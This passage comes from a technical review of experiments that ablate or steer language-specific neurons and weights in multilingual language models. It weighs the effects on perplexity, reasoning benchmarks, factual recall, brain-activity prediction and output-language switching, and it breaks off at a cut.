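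These two dimensions probably have little to do with language itself. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the same model, the two dimensions hold huge, nearly constant values on the first token of any text, averaging about −1,278 and −788. Later layers direct much of their attention to that token. Setting both values to zero raised perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, but fixing them at their averages left it at 4.88. The model needs these constants but not their slight variation from text to text, so zero ablation can make a dimension that only supplies a fixed offset look as if it holds a skill.

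The core contains more than these two dimensions. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues spared both and deleted the most important remaining ones, perplexity rose to 11 after one dimension, 78 after three and 591 after five. When they deleted the same number of dimensions without sparing those two, perplexity rose to 5,218, 37,344 and 41,841. It is unclear how far this fragility extends to other models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that single weights are critical in OLMo, an open model, but zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B did no harm. Other weights in those two models may still be critical, since a weight's size alone does not show whether it is.

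A retraining experiment gives the best evidence that languages share the core. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues deleted the top 1%, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese only. When the deleted weights could change again, 2,000 samples brought perplexity to 6.1 on Chinese and 14.4 on English, close to the original 6.5 and 14.0. When those weights stayed at zero, 200,000 samples restored Chinese to 6.2 but left English at 5,302. Retraining the core on Chinese therefore restored English too. However, the recovery was so fast that training may mainly have restored constants like those Sun and colleagues describe, and training on text in any language could do that.

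### A 2026 replication with brain recordings

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, applied a similar method to six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, and scored each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the sum of its absolute gradients during training. They defined the core as the 1% of weights in each layer and component with the highest total importance over the three languages. Deleting the core from Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

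For the language-specific sets, they ranked all weights by importance in each language and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. The score for French, for example, was

score = French rank − the higher of the English and Chinese ranks

and the top 1% by this score formed the French set. A weight ranked 0.95 for French, 0.30 for English and 0.20 for Chinese scores 0.65. A weight ranked 0.999 in all three scores zero, however much French depends on it.

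Cui and colleagues ran grammatical probes on the model after deleting the core parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from the model's internal vectors. The four properties tested were sentence length, the depth of the syntactic tree, the sentence's main constituents, and whether two coordinated clauses had been swapped. Accuracy fell on all four in all three languages, with the largest drops on constituents and swapped clauses. The researchers did not report the same probes for the language-specific deletions, so it is unclear whether deleting French weights harms French grammar more than English grammar.

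Cui and colleagues compared both kinds of deletion using brain recordings. The recordings came from 112 people (49 native speakers of English, 35 of Chinese and 28 of French) who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes during fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. For each participant, they fitted a linear model that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the language model's final-layer vectors for the same passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on recordings held out from the fitting.

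Deleting the shared core lowered the average correlation over the whole brain by 60.32%. The loss was largest for English and Chinese listeners and smaller for French ones. Deleting one language's parameters had weaker effects, which Cui and colleagues illustrate with the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each deletion lowered prediction accuracy most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French deletions also affected each other's listeners more than they affected Chinese listeners.

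The core result is hard to interpret because a model with a perplexity in the millions has lost nearly everything it learned, including whatever helped predict brain activity. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and propose deleting different proportions of the core, and comparing deletions that harm text prediction equally. Their comparison with random deletion doesn't resolve the problem, because deleting a random 1% of weights leaves a model like LLaMA-2 almost intact. The language-specific results avoid the problem because those models still worked, but brain prediction measures damage to a language only indirectly.

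### Selectivity by exclusion

Both studies removed shared weights from the language-specific sets before measuring the side effects, so the low damage to other languages follows partly from how the sets were defined. If the weights most important for Spanish cannot belong to the Russian region, deleting that region will probably do little harm to Spanish, even if the two languages share many important weights. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) selected neurons in a similar way, choosing those whose activation for one language was more than two standard deviations above the average. It also found that perplexity in the other languages barely changed.

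The definition of the Russian region doesn't guarantee that deleting it will spare other languages. The region can include weights just outside the top 1% for Spanish, and deleting millions of them together might have harmed Spanish badly. Excluding other languages' top weights also doesn't guarantee that deleting the remaining ones will harm Russian, so the tripling of Russian perplexity is evidence that some weights matter much more for Russian than for the other five languages.

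Five of the eleven test languages in the 2024 perplexity tables (Italian, Japanese, Persian, Portuguese and Ukrainian) were not among the six training languages used in the exclusion, and they include every language with heavy spillover. Averaged over all six deletions, the off-target rise in NLL was 0.21 for these five and 0.07 for the training languages. Selectivity is about 7 on the first group and 21 on the second. Similarity between languages could also explain the gap, because the six training languages are mostly distant from one another, while each of the other five closely resembles at least one of them. Adding Ukrainian as a seventh training language would help separate the two explanations. If exclusion matters, deleting the new Russian region should harm Ukrainian less, and it might harm Russian less too, because the region would no longer include the weights that both languages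 need.

When a method tries to exclude parameters that languages share, finding spillover is more informative than finding none. Cui and colleagues' scoring rule penalizes weights that matter for both English and French, yet deleting the weights selected for either language still affected the results for listeners of the other.

Deleting the core harmed Russian far more than deleting the Russian region did, so the excluded weights probably account for most of the model's ability in Russian as well.

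## Loss of reasoning and factual recall when language neurons are ablated at different depths

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that studied linguistic regions, ablated language-specific units in one group of layers at a time. Unlike deleting a language's weights from the whole network at once, this helps show whether the damage arises where the model reads a text, works out an answer or writes one. Removing other languages' units from the middle layers badly damaged the models' English.

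Zhao and colleagues first converted the vectors after each layer into vocabulary tokens and counted how many were English. With non-English prompts, the tokens were mostly non-English in the early and last layers and mostly English in the middle. They therefore proposed a three-stage workflow in which the first layers interpret the prompt and convert it into English, the middle layers solve the task in English, and the last layers convert the result back. They also proposed that attention in the middle layers does the reasoning, while the feed-forward parts supply facts, including facts learned in other languages.

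### Scoring units by the effect of removing them

Their detection method scores a unit by how much its removal changes the output of its layer:

importance = ‖layer output without the unit − layer output with it‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference vector. For a feed-forward neuron and a single token, this is the size of the number that multiplies the output vector v, times the length of v. If a neuron adds 2.64 times v and v has a length of 0.5, it scores 1.32. This shortcut lets the researchers score all of a layer's neurons in one pass. For attention they use an approximation based on how the attention weights would change.

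A unit is any row or column of an attention or feed-forward matrix, so many units are not neurons in the sense used here. One neuron can also count as more than one unit, because removing its column in one feed-forward matrix has the same effect as removing its row in another.

Zhao and colleagues ran 20,000 to 180,000 web documents per language through each model and labelled a unit language-specific if its score passed a threshold on every document. Unlike LAPE, this rule doesn't compare languages, so a unit that matters for every text in every language is labelled as specific to each of them. In Mistral, one of the two main models, such units make up 0.02% of all units. A typical ablation removed about 0.13%, so roughly 15% of a language's set may be units labelled for every language tested.

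### Collapse in summarisation

Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on LLaMA-2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct on XLSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries. They scored the output by its word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L, out of 100). Ablating each language's neurons lowered Vicuna's average score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. After they ablated the same number of random neurons instead, the averages were 26.7 for Vicuna and 25.7 for Mistral.

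Scores this low mean that the models had stopped producing meaningful text. The random control shows that the selected units are unusually important, but not that they matter for only one language. Showing that would require testing the damaged models in other languages, and Zhao and colleagues reported no English scores for this experiment.

### Damage by layer and component

Zhao and colleagues ran the depth experiments on two 32-layer models. In Vicuna, they assigned the first 8 layers to understanding, the next 22 to task-solving and the last 2 to generation. In Mistral, the split was 6, 23 and 3. They ablated one language's units, tested that language and English, and averaged the results over languages. English is therefore the only off-target language in these experiments, and the paper does not report, for example, how ablating German units affects French.

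Besides XLSum, the experiments used XQuAD (questions about a passage), MGSM, and X-CSQA (commonsense questions with five options). The table gives changes in points, calculated from the published scores because a few of the printed differences don't match them. "Others" is the average on-target change.

| Test and units ablated | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
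|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD: understanding layers | −1.0 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| XQuAD: task-solving layers | −16.6 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| XQuAD: generation layers | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| MGSM: task-solving layers | −13.2 | −9.7 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| MGSM: understanding and generation layers | −2.3 | −4.8 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| MGSM: everything except task-solving attention | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
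| MGSM: random units, task-solving layers | −2.0 | −0.9 | −6.8 | −2.3 |
| X-CSQA: task-solving attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −8.6 |
| X-CSQA: task-solving feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| XLSum: generation layers | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Ablating language neurons in the understanding layers of Vicuna and Mistral damages XQuAD performance in the targeted language about eight times as much as in English. In the task-solving layers, the ratio falls to 0.9 in Vicuna and 2.2 in Mistral. Ablating neurons labelled for other languages lowers Vicuna's English mathematics score from 20.4% to 7.2%.

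The choice of layer boundaries makes the result for the understanding layers look better. Zhao and colleagues tried ablating the first 4, 6 and 8 layers and kept the boundary at which the Chinese XQuAD score fell most and the English score least. In Mistral, ablating 8 layers instead of 6 raised the English loss from 0.3 points to 3.8. The boundaries also depend on how the process is divided, and Zhang and colleagues later used four parts instead of three.

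For mathematics in Mistral, ablating random units in the task-solving layers lowered the English score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points lost when language-specific units were ablated. The choice of units mattered for the other languages, which lost 2.3 points with random units and 7.9 with language-specific ones. It also mattered for English in Vicuna, where ablating random units lowered the score by only 2.0 of a possible 20.4 points, compared with 13.2 for language-specific units.

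Ablating units in the generation layers lowered the non-English summarisation average by only 3% in Vicuna and 6% in Mistral, whereas the earlier ablation across all layers made it collapse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the later test sparing units associated with English. But that test also covered far fewer layers, so either difference, or both, could account for the smaller drop. If their explanation is right, the original collapse was partly due to ablating units that English also uses.

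### English losses from attention units

The X-CSQA rows suggest that the English damage comes mainly from ablating attention units in the task-solving layers. Ablating these units lowered the English score by 24.1 points in Vicuna and 10.5 in Mistral, while ablating feed-forward units in the same layers lowered it by half a point at most. The mathematics results agree, since English scores fell little when the researchers spared the attention units in the middle layers. A study restricted to feed-forward neurons, such as that of Tang and colleagues, would have missed most of this side effect.

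The averages hide an even stranger pattern. The next table shows the X-CSQA changes for each language's task-solving attention units.

| Units ablated | Vicuna, same language | Vicuna, English | Mistral, same language | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.4 | −23.0 | −7.7 | −11.3 |
| French | −9.0 | −25.2 | −13.0 | −6.4 |
| Chinese | −14.3 | −25.2 | −4.7 | −7.0 |
| Spanish | −19.3 | −37.4 | −11.6 | −17.2 |
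| Russian | −3.1 | −9.5 | −5.8 | −10.6 |

In nine of the ten cases, English lost more points than the language whose units were ablated. English's higher starting score doesn't explain the largest losses. Ablating Vicuna's Spanish units lowered the English score from 57.8% to 20.4% and the Spanish score from 44.3% to 25.0%. Since guessing would score 20%, English lost 99% of its margin above chance and Spanish lost 79%. Calling these units specific to Spanish would therefore be misleading.

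### Whether the middle layers reason in English

Zhao and colleagues found that ablation in the task-solving layers harms performance in every language, and they conclude that the models rely on English in those layers. But the same losses would appear if the selected neurons carried out general computation that all languages need, and the selection rule does not exclude such neurons.

They addressed this objection in an appendix, using Mistral and MGSM. Ablating all language-specific units except the task-solving attention had lowered the non-English average by 8.0 points and left English at 46.2%. When they also spared units shared with English, the non-English loss was 6.1 points and English scored 45.8%. When they spared only the units shared by all languages, the loss was 7.6 points. They inferred that the overlapping units are not general-purpose, since ablating them did not harm English.

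This is reasonable evidence about the units tested. But every version of the experiment left intact the task-solving attention, where ablation harms English. Settling the question would have required ablating the Spanish attention units shared with English separately from those that are not.

Vicuna's German result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model translates German into English before reasoning. If it did, damaging its English reasoning should have harmed German too, yet English lost 23.0 points and German lost 0.4. Mistral shows no such contrast, so this single result is weak evidence.

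A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that languages share units. Zhao and colleagues trained only the units selected for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili in the base version of Mistral, using 400 documents in the relevant language. Averaged over the four tests, the target languages gained 1.7 to 2.9 points. English gained 3.5, from 41.1 to 44.6, although the training included no English text. Training random units left English at 40.8. The researchers attribute these results to a clear division of labour between units, but the simplest explanation for the English gain is that English uses those units too.

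English may have no special role in the middle layers. In Chinese Llama, a version of Llama trained further on Chinese, these layers decoded mostly to Chinese tokens whatever the language of the prompt. The decoded language seems to follow the training data. Decoding a vector to an English token only shows that this token is the nearest vocabulary item, so the computation could be largely independent of language.

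A follow-up by several of the same researchers moved towards that view. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, applied a similar detection method to 20 models and six languages. They separated units selected for all six languages (shared) from the rest of each language's set (exclusive), and compared the damage per unit:

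relative importance = (rise in perplexity ÷ number of units, shared) ÷ (the same ratio, exclusive)

In older models, such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, shared and language-specific units were about equally important. In the Qwen2.5 series, ablating the shared units often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than ablating the language-specific ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared units of recent models support abstract reasoning that is not tied to any particular language. This revises the earlier claim that shared units are merely a subset of the language-specific ones.

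Their perplexity results can't establish the claim about reasoning, because perplexity would also rise sharply if the shared set contained units that supply constants the network needs, as the massive activations in LLaMA-2 do. The label "exclusive" is also loose, since it includes units selected for five of the six languages. The comparison does show that many units labeled as language-specific are indispensable to every language tested, so the English losses more likely come from damage to general computation.

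### Factual recall and entry into the middle layers

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) took pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and another language, and averaged their vectors in each layer of LLaMA3-8B to find a shared centre. They ranked feed-forward neurons in the first 20 layers by how far each one's output moved a sentence's vector towards that centre. For each language, they zeroed the top 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, and asked the model factual questions from the MKQA benchmark.

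The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1). They cover only questions on which the intact model scored above 0.5. The last column measures how closely the neurons' activation tracks whether a sentence is in that language. Values above 0.1 are usually taken as a correlation.

| Language | F1 before | Change after ablation | Change, random neurons | Link to the language |
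|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

The two most damaging sets, those for Dutch and Italian, have almost no link to their own languages and share about 857 of their 1,000 neurons, based on the published overlap. A method that looks for language-specific firing would hardly select these neurons, yet removing them destroys most of the model's recall in Italian. Tezuka and Inoue also found that Japanese and Korean sentences never fully merge with English ones in the middle layers. That might explain why those languages lose less, although the experiment doesn't test it.

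An experiment that erased facts instead of ablating neurons points to the same layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1 to forget a set of facts by intervening at one layer at a time. At layer 2, the model forgot them in every language, but its accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. Neither language had been part of the erasure training. Intervening at layer 9 cut accuracy on the unwanted facts to 2% or less in all seven languages, while accuracy on the facts to be kept was still 49% in German and 61% in Italian. At layer 30 the erasure failed, and the model still answered 86% of the questions about unwanted facts correctly in English. The model apparently uses the middle layers to retrieve the same stored facts in several languages, while damage close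 to the input prevents it from using a language at all.

### Neurons found with English facts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used only English prompts to find neurons tied to a type of fact, then tested whether other languages share them. They studied 12 relations, meaning links between two things in a fact, such as a company and its chief executive. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 with prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

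They ranked units by average precision, as Kojima and colleagues did, but for relations instead of languages. They counted each output of the three feed-forward matrices as a unit, for a total of 835,584 in the smaller model. They then zeroed the top 3,000 units for each relation. Most of these are in the middle layers, unlike the LAPE neurons of LLaMA-2. They tested the model on 50 facts per relation, about people, companies and places that had not appeared during selection.

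For most relations, ablating the units selected for that relation lowered accuracy on it in English, while zeroing 3,000 random units had little effect. Liu and colleagues also translated the test prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. In the smaller model, ablating the same units lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages. The selection method didn't favor units active in several languages, so it didn't guarantee this result.

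Liu and colleagues attribute these losses to the model translating prompts into English in the middle layers. Ablating a relation detector that works equally well in any language would produce the same losses. Names could also contribute. "NVIDIA" is written the same way in German, French and English, so a unit that responds to technology companies would help in all three. That explanation is weaker for Chinese and Japanese, but the model answered many questions wrongly in those languages even before ablation, so it had less accuracy to lose.

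The larger model produced an exception. Ablating its units for the country where a landmark is located eliminated correct answers in English but not in German. If the model always processed German questions through English, it should have failed in German as well. At least for this relation, the model can reach the answer in German without the units required for the English answer.

### Reasoning in several languages within one prompt

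The studies above tested languages one at a time. In *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 simulate a group of experts who each reasoned in a different language and compared notes until they agreed. They selected neurons with LAPE, zeroed the neurons for one language during the discussion, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge whether the reasoning in each language was logically sound.

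Ablating a language's neurons lowered soundness by an average of 8.31% in that language and 1.60% in the others, across both models and two tests (MGSM for mathematics and XCOPA for commonsense). Tran and colleagues conclude that the models have separate reasoning structures for each language. The table shows the results behind these averages for mathematics in the 8-billion-parameter model, with soundness in percent of the baseline and accuracy in percentage points.

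| Neurons ablated | Soundness, same language | Soundness, other languages | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Spanish | +1.3 | +8.2 | −5.3 |
| French | −24.1 | −10.0 | −7.3 |
| Japanese | −27.4 | +1.2 | −7.6 |
| Chinese | −2.5 | −4.8 | −3.1 |

The off-target average is small partly because large changes cancel out. Ablating French neurons lowered the other languages' scores by 10%, while ablating Spanish neurons appeared to raise them by 8.2%. Such gains are possible, and removing a language's direction from the model's vectors can also improve reasoning, but the Spanish ablation lowered final-answer accuracy by 5.3 points. Random ablation changed accuracy by about one point at most. In the 70-billion-parameter model, soundness in mathematics fell by an average of only 2.2% on target and 0.8% off target.

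It is also uncertain whether these neurons do reasoning. Tran and colleagues regard LAPE neurons in the intermediate layers as reasoning neurons because the text decoded there is mostly English, which they take as a sign that the model has already understood the prompt. They didn't test comprehension separately. Neurons that help the model write Japanese could lie in the same layers, and if removing them garbled the written steps of a Japanese solution, the judge might mark those steps as illogical. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some further reason for caution, as it found that Korean-specific neurons in the early layers were much less active on mathematics than on general tasks. The fall in final-answer accuracy is better evidence that the ablation affects the solution as well as its wording.

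The results probably differ from those of Zhao and colleagues mostly because of how the neurons were selected. LAPE excludes attention units and neurons that fire in every language, so it leaves out the units whose ablation damaged English most in their 2024 experiments.

In some models, neurons selective for one language can also support a skill in another. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports English mathematics scores on GSM8K, the test from which MGSM was translated, after masking Chinese-selective neurons. After subtracting the effect of masking equally many random neurons, accuracy changed by +0.7 points in Mistral-7B, −1.3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −10.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Masking just 2,293 Chinese-selective neurons in Mistral raised the NLL on Chinese by 6.09, so a weak ablation doesn't explain the small change in its mathematics score. The paper attributes the differences between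 models to how much Chinese mathematics was in their training data, but the developers haven't published those amounts, and three models of different sizes can't confirm the explanation. Masking neurons selective for computer code lowered English mathematics scores more than masking the Chinese-selective ones in all three models, by 16 to 24 points.

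## Mixed-language text and altered content when the output language is steered

Ablating a language's neurons can change which language a model writes in, as well as how well it writes. In a 2024 example from Tang and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answered in Traditional Chinese mixed with English after they zeroed the neurons that LAPE had selected for Simplified Chinese. The model could still write Chinese, but in the language's other script. This fits later evidence from Verma and colleagues that LAPE neurons respond largely to script. One chosen example can't show how often such mixing happens.

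Even without intervention, chatbots sometimes code-switch, answering in English when the user wanted another language. Amplifying the neurons for the wanted language looks like a simple remedy, and it should correct the language without changing the rest of the answer if those neurons control only the choice of language.

### Steering models that have been told which language to use

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested this remedy under realistic conditions, using chat models and English prompts that named the language of the answer. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used base models and prompts that did not specify the answer's language.

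They followed Kojima and colleagues, taking 1,000 units from each end of the average-precision ranking and fixing each one at its median value for the target language. They had also tested LAPE on Japanese summaries, but it switched only 0.1% of the outputs to Japanese, compared with 1.6% for average precision.

The models were the chat versions of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B, plus BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. Each model answered 400 questions per language from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions, and summarised 888 news articles per language from XLSum. An automatic classifier identified the language of each output.

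The reported average effects are small, with wrong-language output falling by 0.83% and word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) rising by 0.1%. The 48 changes in the main results average to a fall of 2.5 percentage points, but BLOOMZ's two Japanese results account for most of that. Without them, the average fall is 0.8 points, close to the published figure. The table below shows how widely the results vary.

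| Model, language and task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, Japanese, Dolly | 72% | 25% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| BLOOMZ, Japanese, XLSum | 85% | 46% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, Japanese, Dolly | 7% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, Japanese, XLSum | 100% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-13B, Chinese, Dolly | 44% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
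| Llama-2-13B, Chinese, XLSum | 18% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BLOOMZ, Indonesian, XLSum | 13% | 34% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In 13 of the 48 cases, steering towards a language produced more text in other languages. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of units they fixed at each end of the ranking from 50 to 1,000, the share of summaries in the wrong language rose from 18% to 29% for Chinese in Llama-2-13B but fell from 85% to 49% for Japanese in BLOOMZ.

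Xie and colleagues report no control with random units, so the harm in Llama-2-13B might come from shifting any 2,000 units. Small changes also deserve little weight, because the rate of wrong-language output for Llama-3-8B on Japanese summaries is 2% in the main results but 11% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same experiment.

In the appendix, Xie and colleagues also tested whether units shared with English cause the failures. They removed those units from the target-language set and zeroed the English units. For Chinese summaries, wrong-language output rose from 29% to 55% in Llama-2-13B and from 4% to 38% in Llama-3-8B. The instruction to write in Chinese was in English, so zeroing the English units may have kept the models from following it. The removed units may also have been useful for Chinese. The experiment made both changes together, so it can't separate these explanations.

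### Target-language tokens that gain probability but lose

To see why most answers kept their original language, Xie and colleagues counted the target-language tokens among the 20 most probable at each generation step and recorded the highest rank any of them reached. For Japanese summaries in Llama-2-7B, steering usually raised the count or the rank, but seldom made a Japanese token the most probable.

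The models always chose the most probable token, so steering changed the output only when it made a different token the most probable. Suppose steering triples the probability of the best Japanese token from 5% to 15% while an English token stays at 60%. The model still writes the English token, and it then predicts the next token from English text.

Xie and colleagues suggest combining steering with other ways of choosing tokens, such as random sampling. Sampling would sometimes pick the Japanese token, but it would also add English tokens to text that was already in the right language. Earlier work had found that more random sampling worsens language confusion, so Xie and colleagues avoided it in their own tests.

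### Changed content or different wording

Xie and colleagues also used BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, to check whether steering moved each answer closer to the reference answer or further from it. They counted only changes in score of more than 0.1. The results for Japanese are below, in percent of answers.

| Task and model | Switched to Japanese | Switched to a wrong language | Closer to reference | Further from reference |
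|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 20 | 16 | 31 | 7 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 18 | 13 | 26 | 9 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 6 | 19 | 18 |
| Dolly, BLOOMZ | 58 | 5 | 22 | 11 |
| XLSum, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| XLSum, Llama-2-13B | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| XLSum, Llama-3-8B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| XLSum, BLOOMZ | 44 | 7 | 24 | 7 |

The average effects are small because many changes toward and away from the target language offset each other. On the Dolly questions, steering Llama-2-7B changed the language of more than a third of its answers, and nearly half of those changes were away from the target language.

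The wording changed far more often than the language. Xie and colleagues counted the content as changed if the similarity between the old and new answers was below 0.8. By their counts, this happened in 64% to 99% of answers, depending on the model, language and task, although they state that it exceeded 90% everywhere. They conclude that language neurons are also involved in generating content, which would explain why correcting the language did not reliably improve the answers.

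The scores support a weaker conclusion, because one changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it, an open question has many good answers, and a paraphrase could also score below 0.8. In Llama-2-13B, 94% of the Japanese summaries changed by this standard, yet 86% stayed within 0.1 of their earlier similarity to the reference. Most seem to have become different summaries of about the same quality.

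ROUGE-L scores also show no clear sign of damaged content. If a summary in the wrong language scores zero, which is roughly true for Japanese, the change of language can account for the scores without any loss of content. Before steering, 15% of BLOOMZ's summaries on the Japanese task were in Japanese and the average score was 0.02, or about 0.13 per summary in Japanese. Steering raised the share to 54%, which at the same quality would give an average of 0.07. The measured average was 0.08. On the Indonesian task, the same calculation predicts a fall from 0.19 to 0.14, which matches the score Xie and colleagues measured. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded.

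The calculation also explains a result that Xie and colleagues cite as evidence of interference. Steering Llama-3-8B cut wrong-language answers to the Japanese Dolly questions from 7% to 2% without raising ROUGE-L. If that 5% of answers went from a score of zero to the average of 0.14, the overall score would rise by only 0.007, which rounding could hide.

A better test would check the facts only in answers that were in the right language both before and after steering. It would also shift the same number of randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts, to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the text.

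### Gibberish or another language after ablation

Besides the entry neurons of their factual-recall test, which move a sentence's vector towards the shared centre, Tezuka and Inoue looked in layers 21 to 32 for exit neurons, which move it back out towards a particular language. (They call the two groups Type-1 and Type-2 transfer neurons.) The score for an exit neuron is

score = average of [cos(h + neuron's output, c) − cos(h, c)]

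where h is the sentence's vector just before the feed-forward part of the layer, c is the average vector of sentences in the language at that layer, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A high score means that the neuron turns sentences towards the language's region.

Exit neurons are more language-specific than entry neurons, but languages still share many of them. Based on the published overlap, Dutch and Italian share about 675 of their top 1,000 exit neurons in LLaMA3-8B, and Japanese and Korean share about 540.

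Tezuka and Inoue zeroed 1,000 neurons at a time while three models responded to open-ended writing prompts in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. They read 50 outputs per language, relying on machine translation for Korean, Dutch and Italian because they are not proficient in them. Their judgments of fluency are therefore tentative.

| Model | Entry neurons ablated | Exit neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
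| LLaMA3-8B | Gibberish in all four languages | Often gibberish, sometimes coherent text in another language |
| Mistral-7B | Less fluent, with repetition in Italian and short fragments in Dutch | Less fluent, occasionally coherent text in another language |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mostly coherent, with less varied sentences | Much repetition, with some answers in another language or in two at once |

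When a model switched languages coherently, it often still did the task. When asked in Japanese to write an email apologizing for a missed deadline, LLaMA3-8B without its Japanese exit neurons wrote it in English. When asked in Japanese about climate change, Aya answered in Chinese and named the same main causes as it had before the intervention, burning fossil fuels and deforestation. It answered a Korean question about overpopulation in Korean, but wrote the word for overpopulation and a heading in Japanese.

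Tezuka and Inoue's examples are better evidence than Xie's similarity scores on whether the language of an answer can change without changing its content, because a reader can see that the answer stayed the same. But Tezuka and Inoue don't say how many outputs switched language, so the examples show only that this is possible.

The differences between models probably reflect how much each ablation disturbed the network. Tezuka and Inoue compared a language's average vector at layer 20 before and after ablating its entry neurons, where a similarity of 1 would mean no change in direction. The similarity was 0.83 to 0.88 in Mistral and 0.89 to 0.95 in Aya, but between −0.15 and 0.06 in LLaMA3-8B, where the original direction was almost entirely lost. Ablating another language's entry neurons lowered the similarity about as much.

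On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual multiple-choice exam, LLaMA3-8B scored exactly zero in Japanese, Korean and French after the ablation, down from between 20% and 27%. Guessing would have got some questions right, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. Mistral and Aya lost 8 to 11 points on the same test. The entry sets in LLaMA3-8B may include neurons that supply constants the whole network needs, like those Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA-2, but Tezuka and Inoue didn't test this.

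Ablating a language's exit neurons does less damage to other languages, except those that share many of these neurons. In LLaMA3-8B's last layer, ablating Italian exit neurons left a similarity of 0.52 for Italian, and ablating Dutch ones left 0.59. For Korean, the similarity was 0.34 after ablating Korean exit neurons and 0.79 after ablating Dutch ones.

### Adding activations, and falling back to other languages

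The way an experimenter amplifies neurons also affects whether the language changes. Gurgurov and colleagues compared replacement, which sets a neuron to its average b on the target language, with addition:

new activation = old activation + b

If a neuron has activations of 0.2 and 1.0 on two tokens and b is 0.8, replacing the activations with b gives 0.8 on both tokens and erases the difference between them. Adding b gives 1.0 and 1.8, which preserves the difference.

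Both methods were tested on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. The model had to answer in a language that the prompt did not mention. The figures are the percentage of answers in the target language for LAPE neurons chosen at two cutoffs.

| Intervention | Top 1% of neurons | Top 5% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Replace target-language activations | 23.1 | 32.8 |
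| Replace, and zero the input language's neurons | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| Add to target-language activations | 30.5 | 43.3 |
| Add, and zero the input language's neurons | 42.3 | 55.4 |

Gurgurov and colleagues say addition works better because it is less disruptive. It may also steer the model more strongly, because once the model starts writing in the target language, the neurons' natural activations rise and add to the boost. Even the best method failed in almost half the cases, and success was less common for languages with little training data.

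These tests measured only the language of the answers, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the answers needs more study. Their examples show that an answer's content can change with its language. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model steered to German answered that it came from Germany. When asked its name in French, the model steered to Korean gave a Korean name. Germany is a likely way to complete the sentence once the text is in German, so no neuron needs to store these facts about the speaker.

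In a separate experiment they suppressed the neurons of one widely used language after another while Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 English questions.

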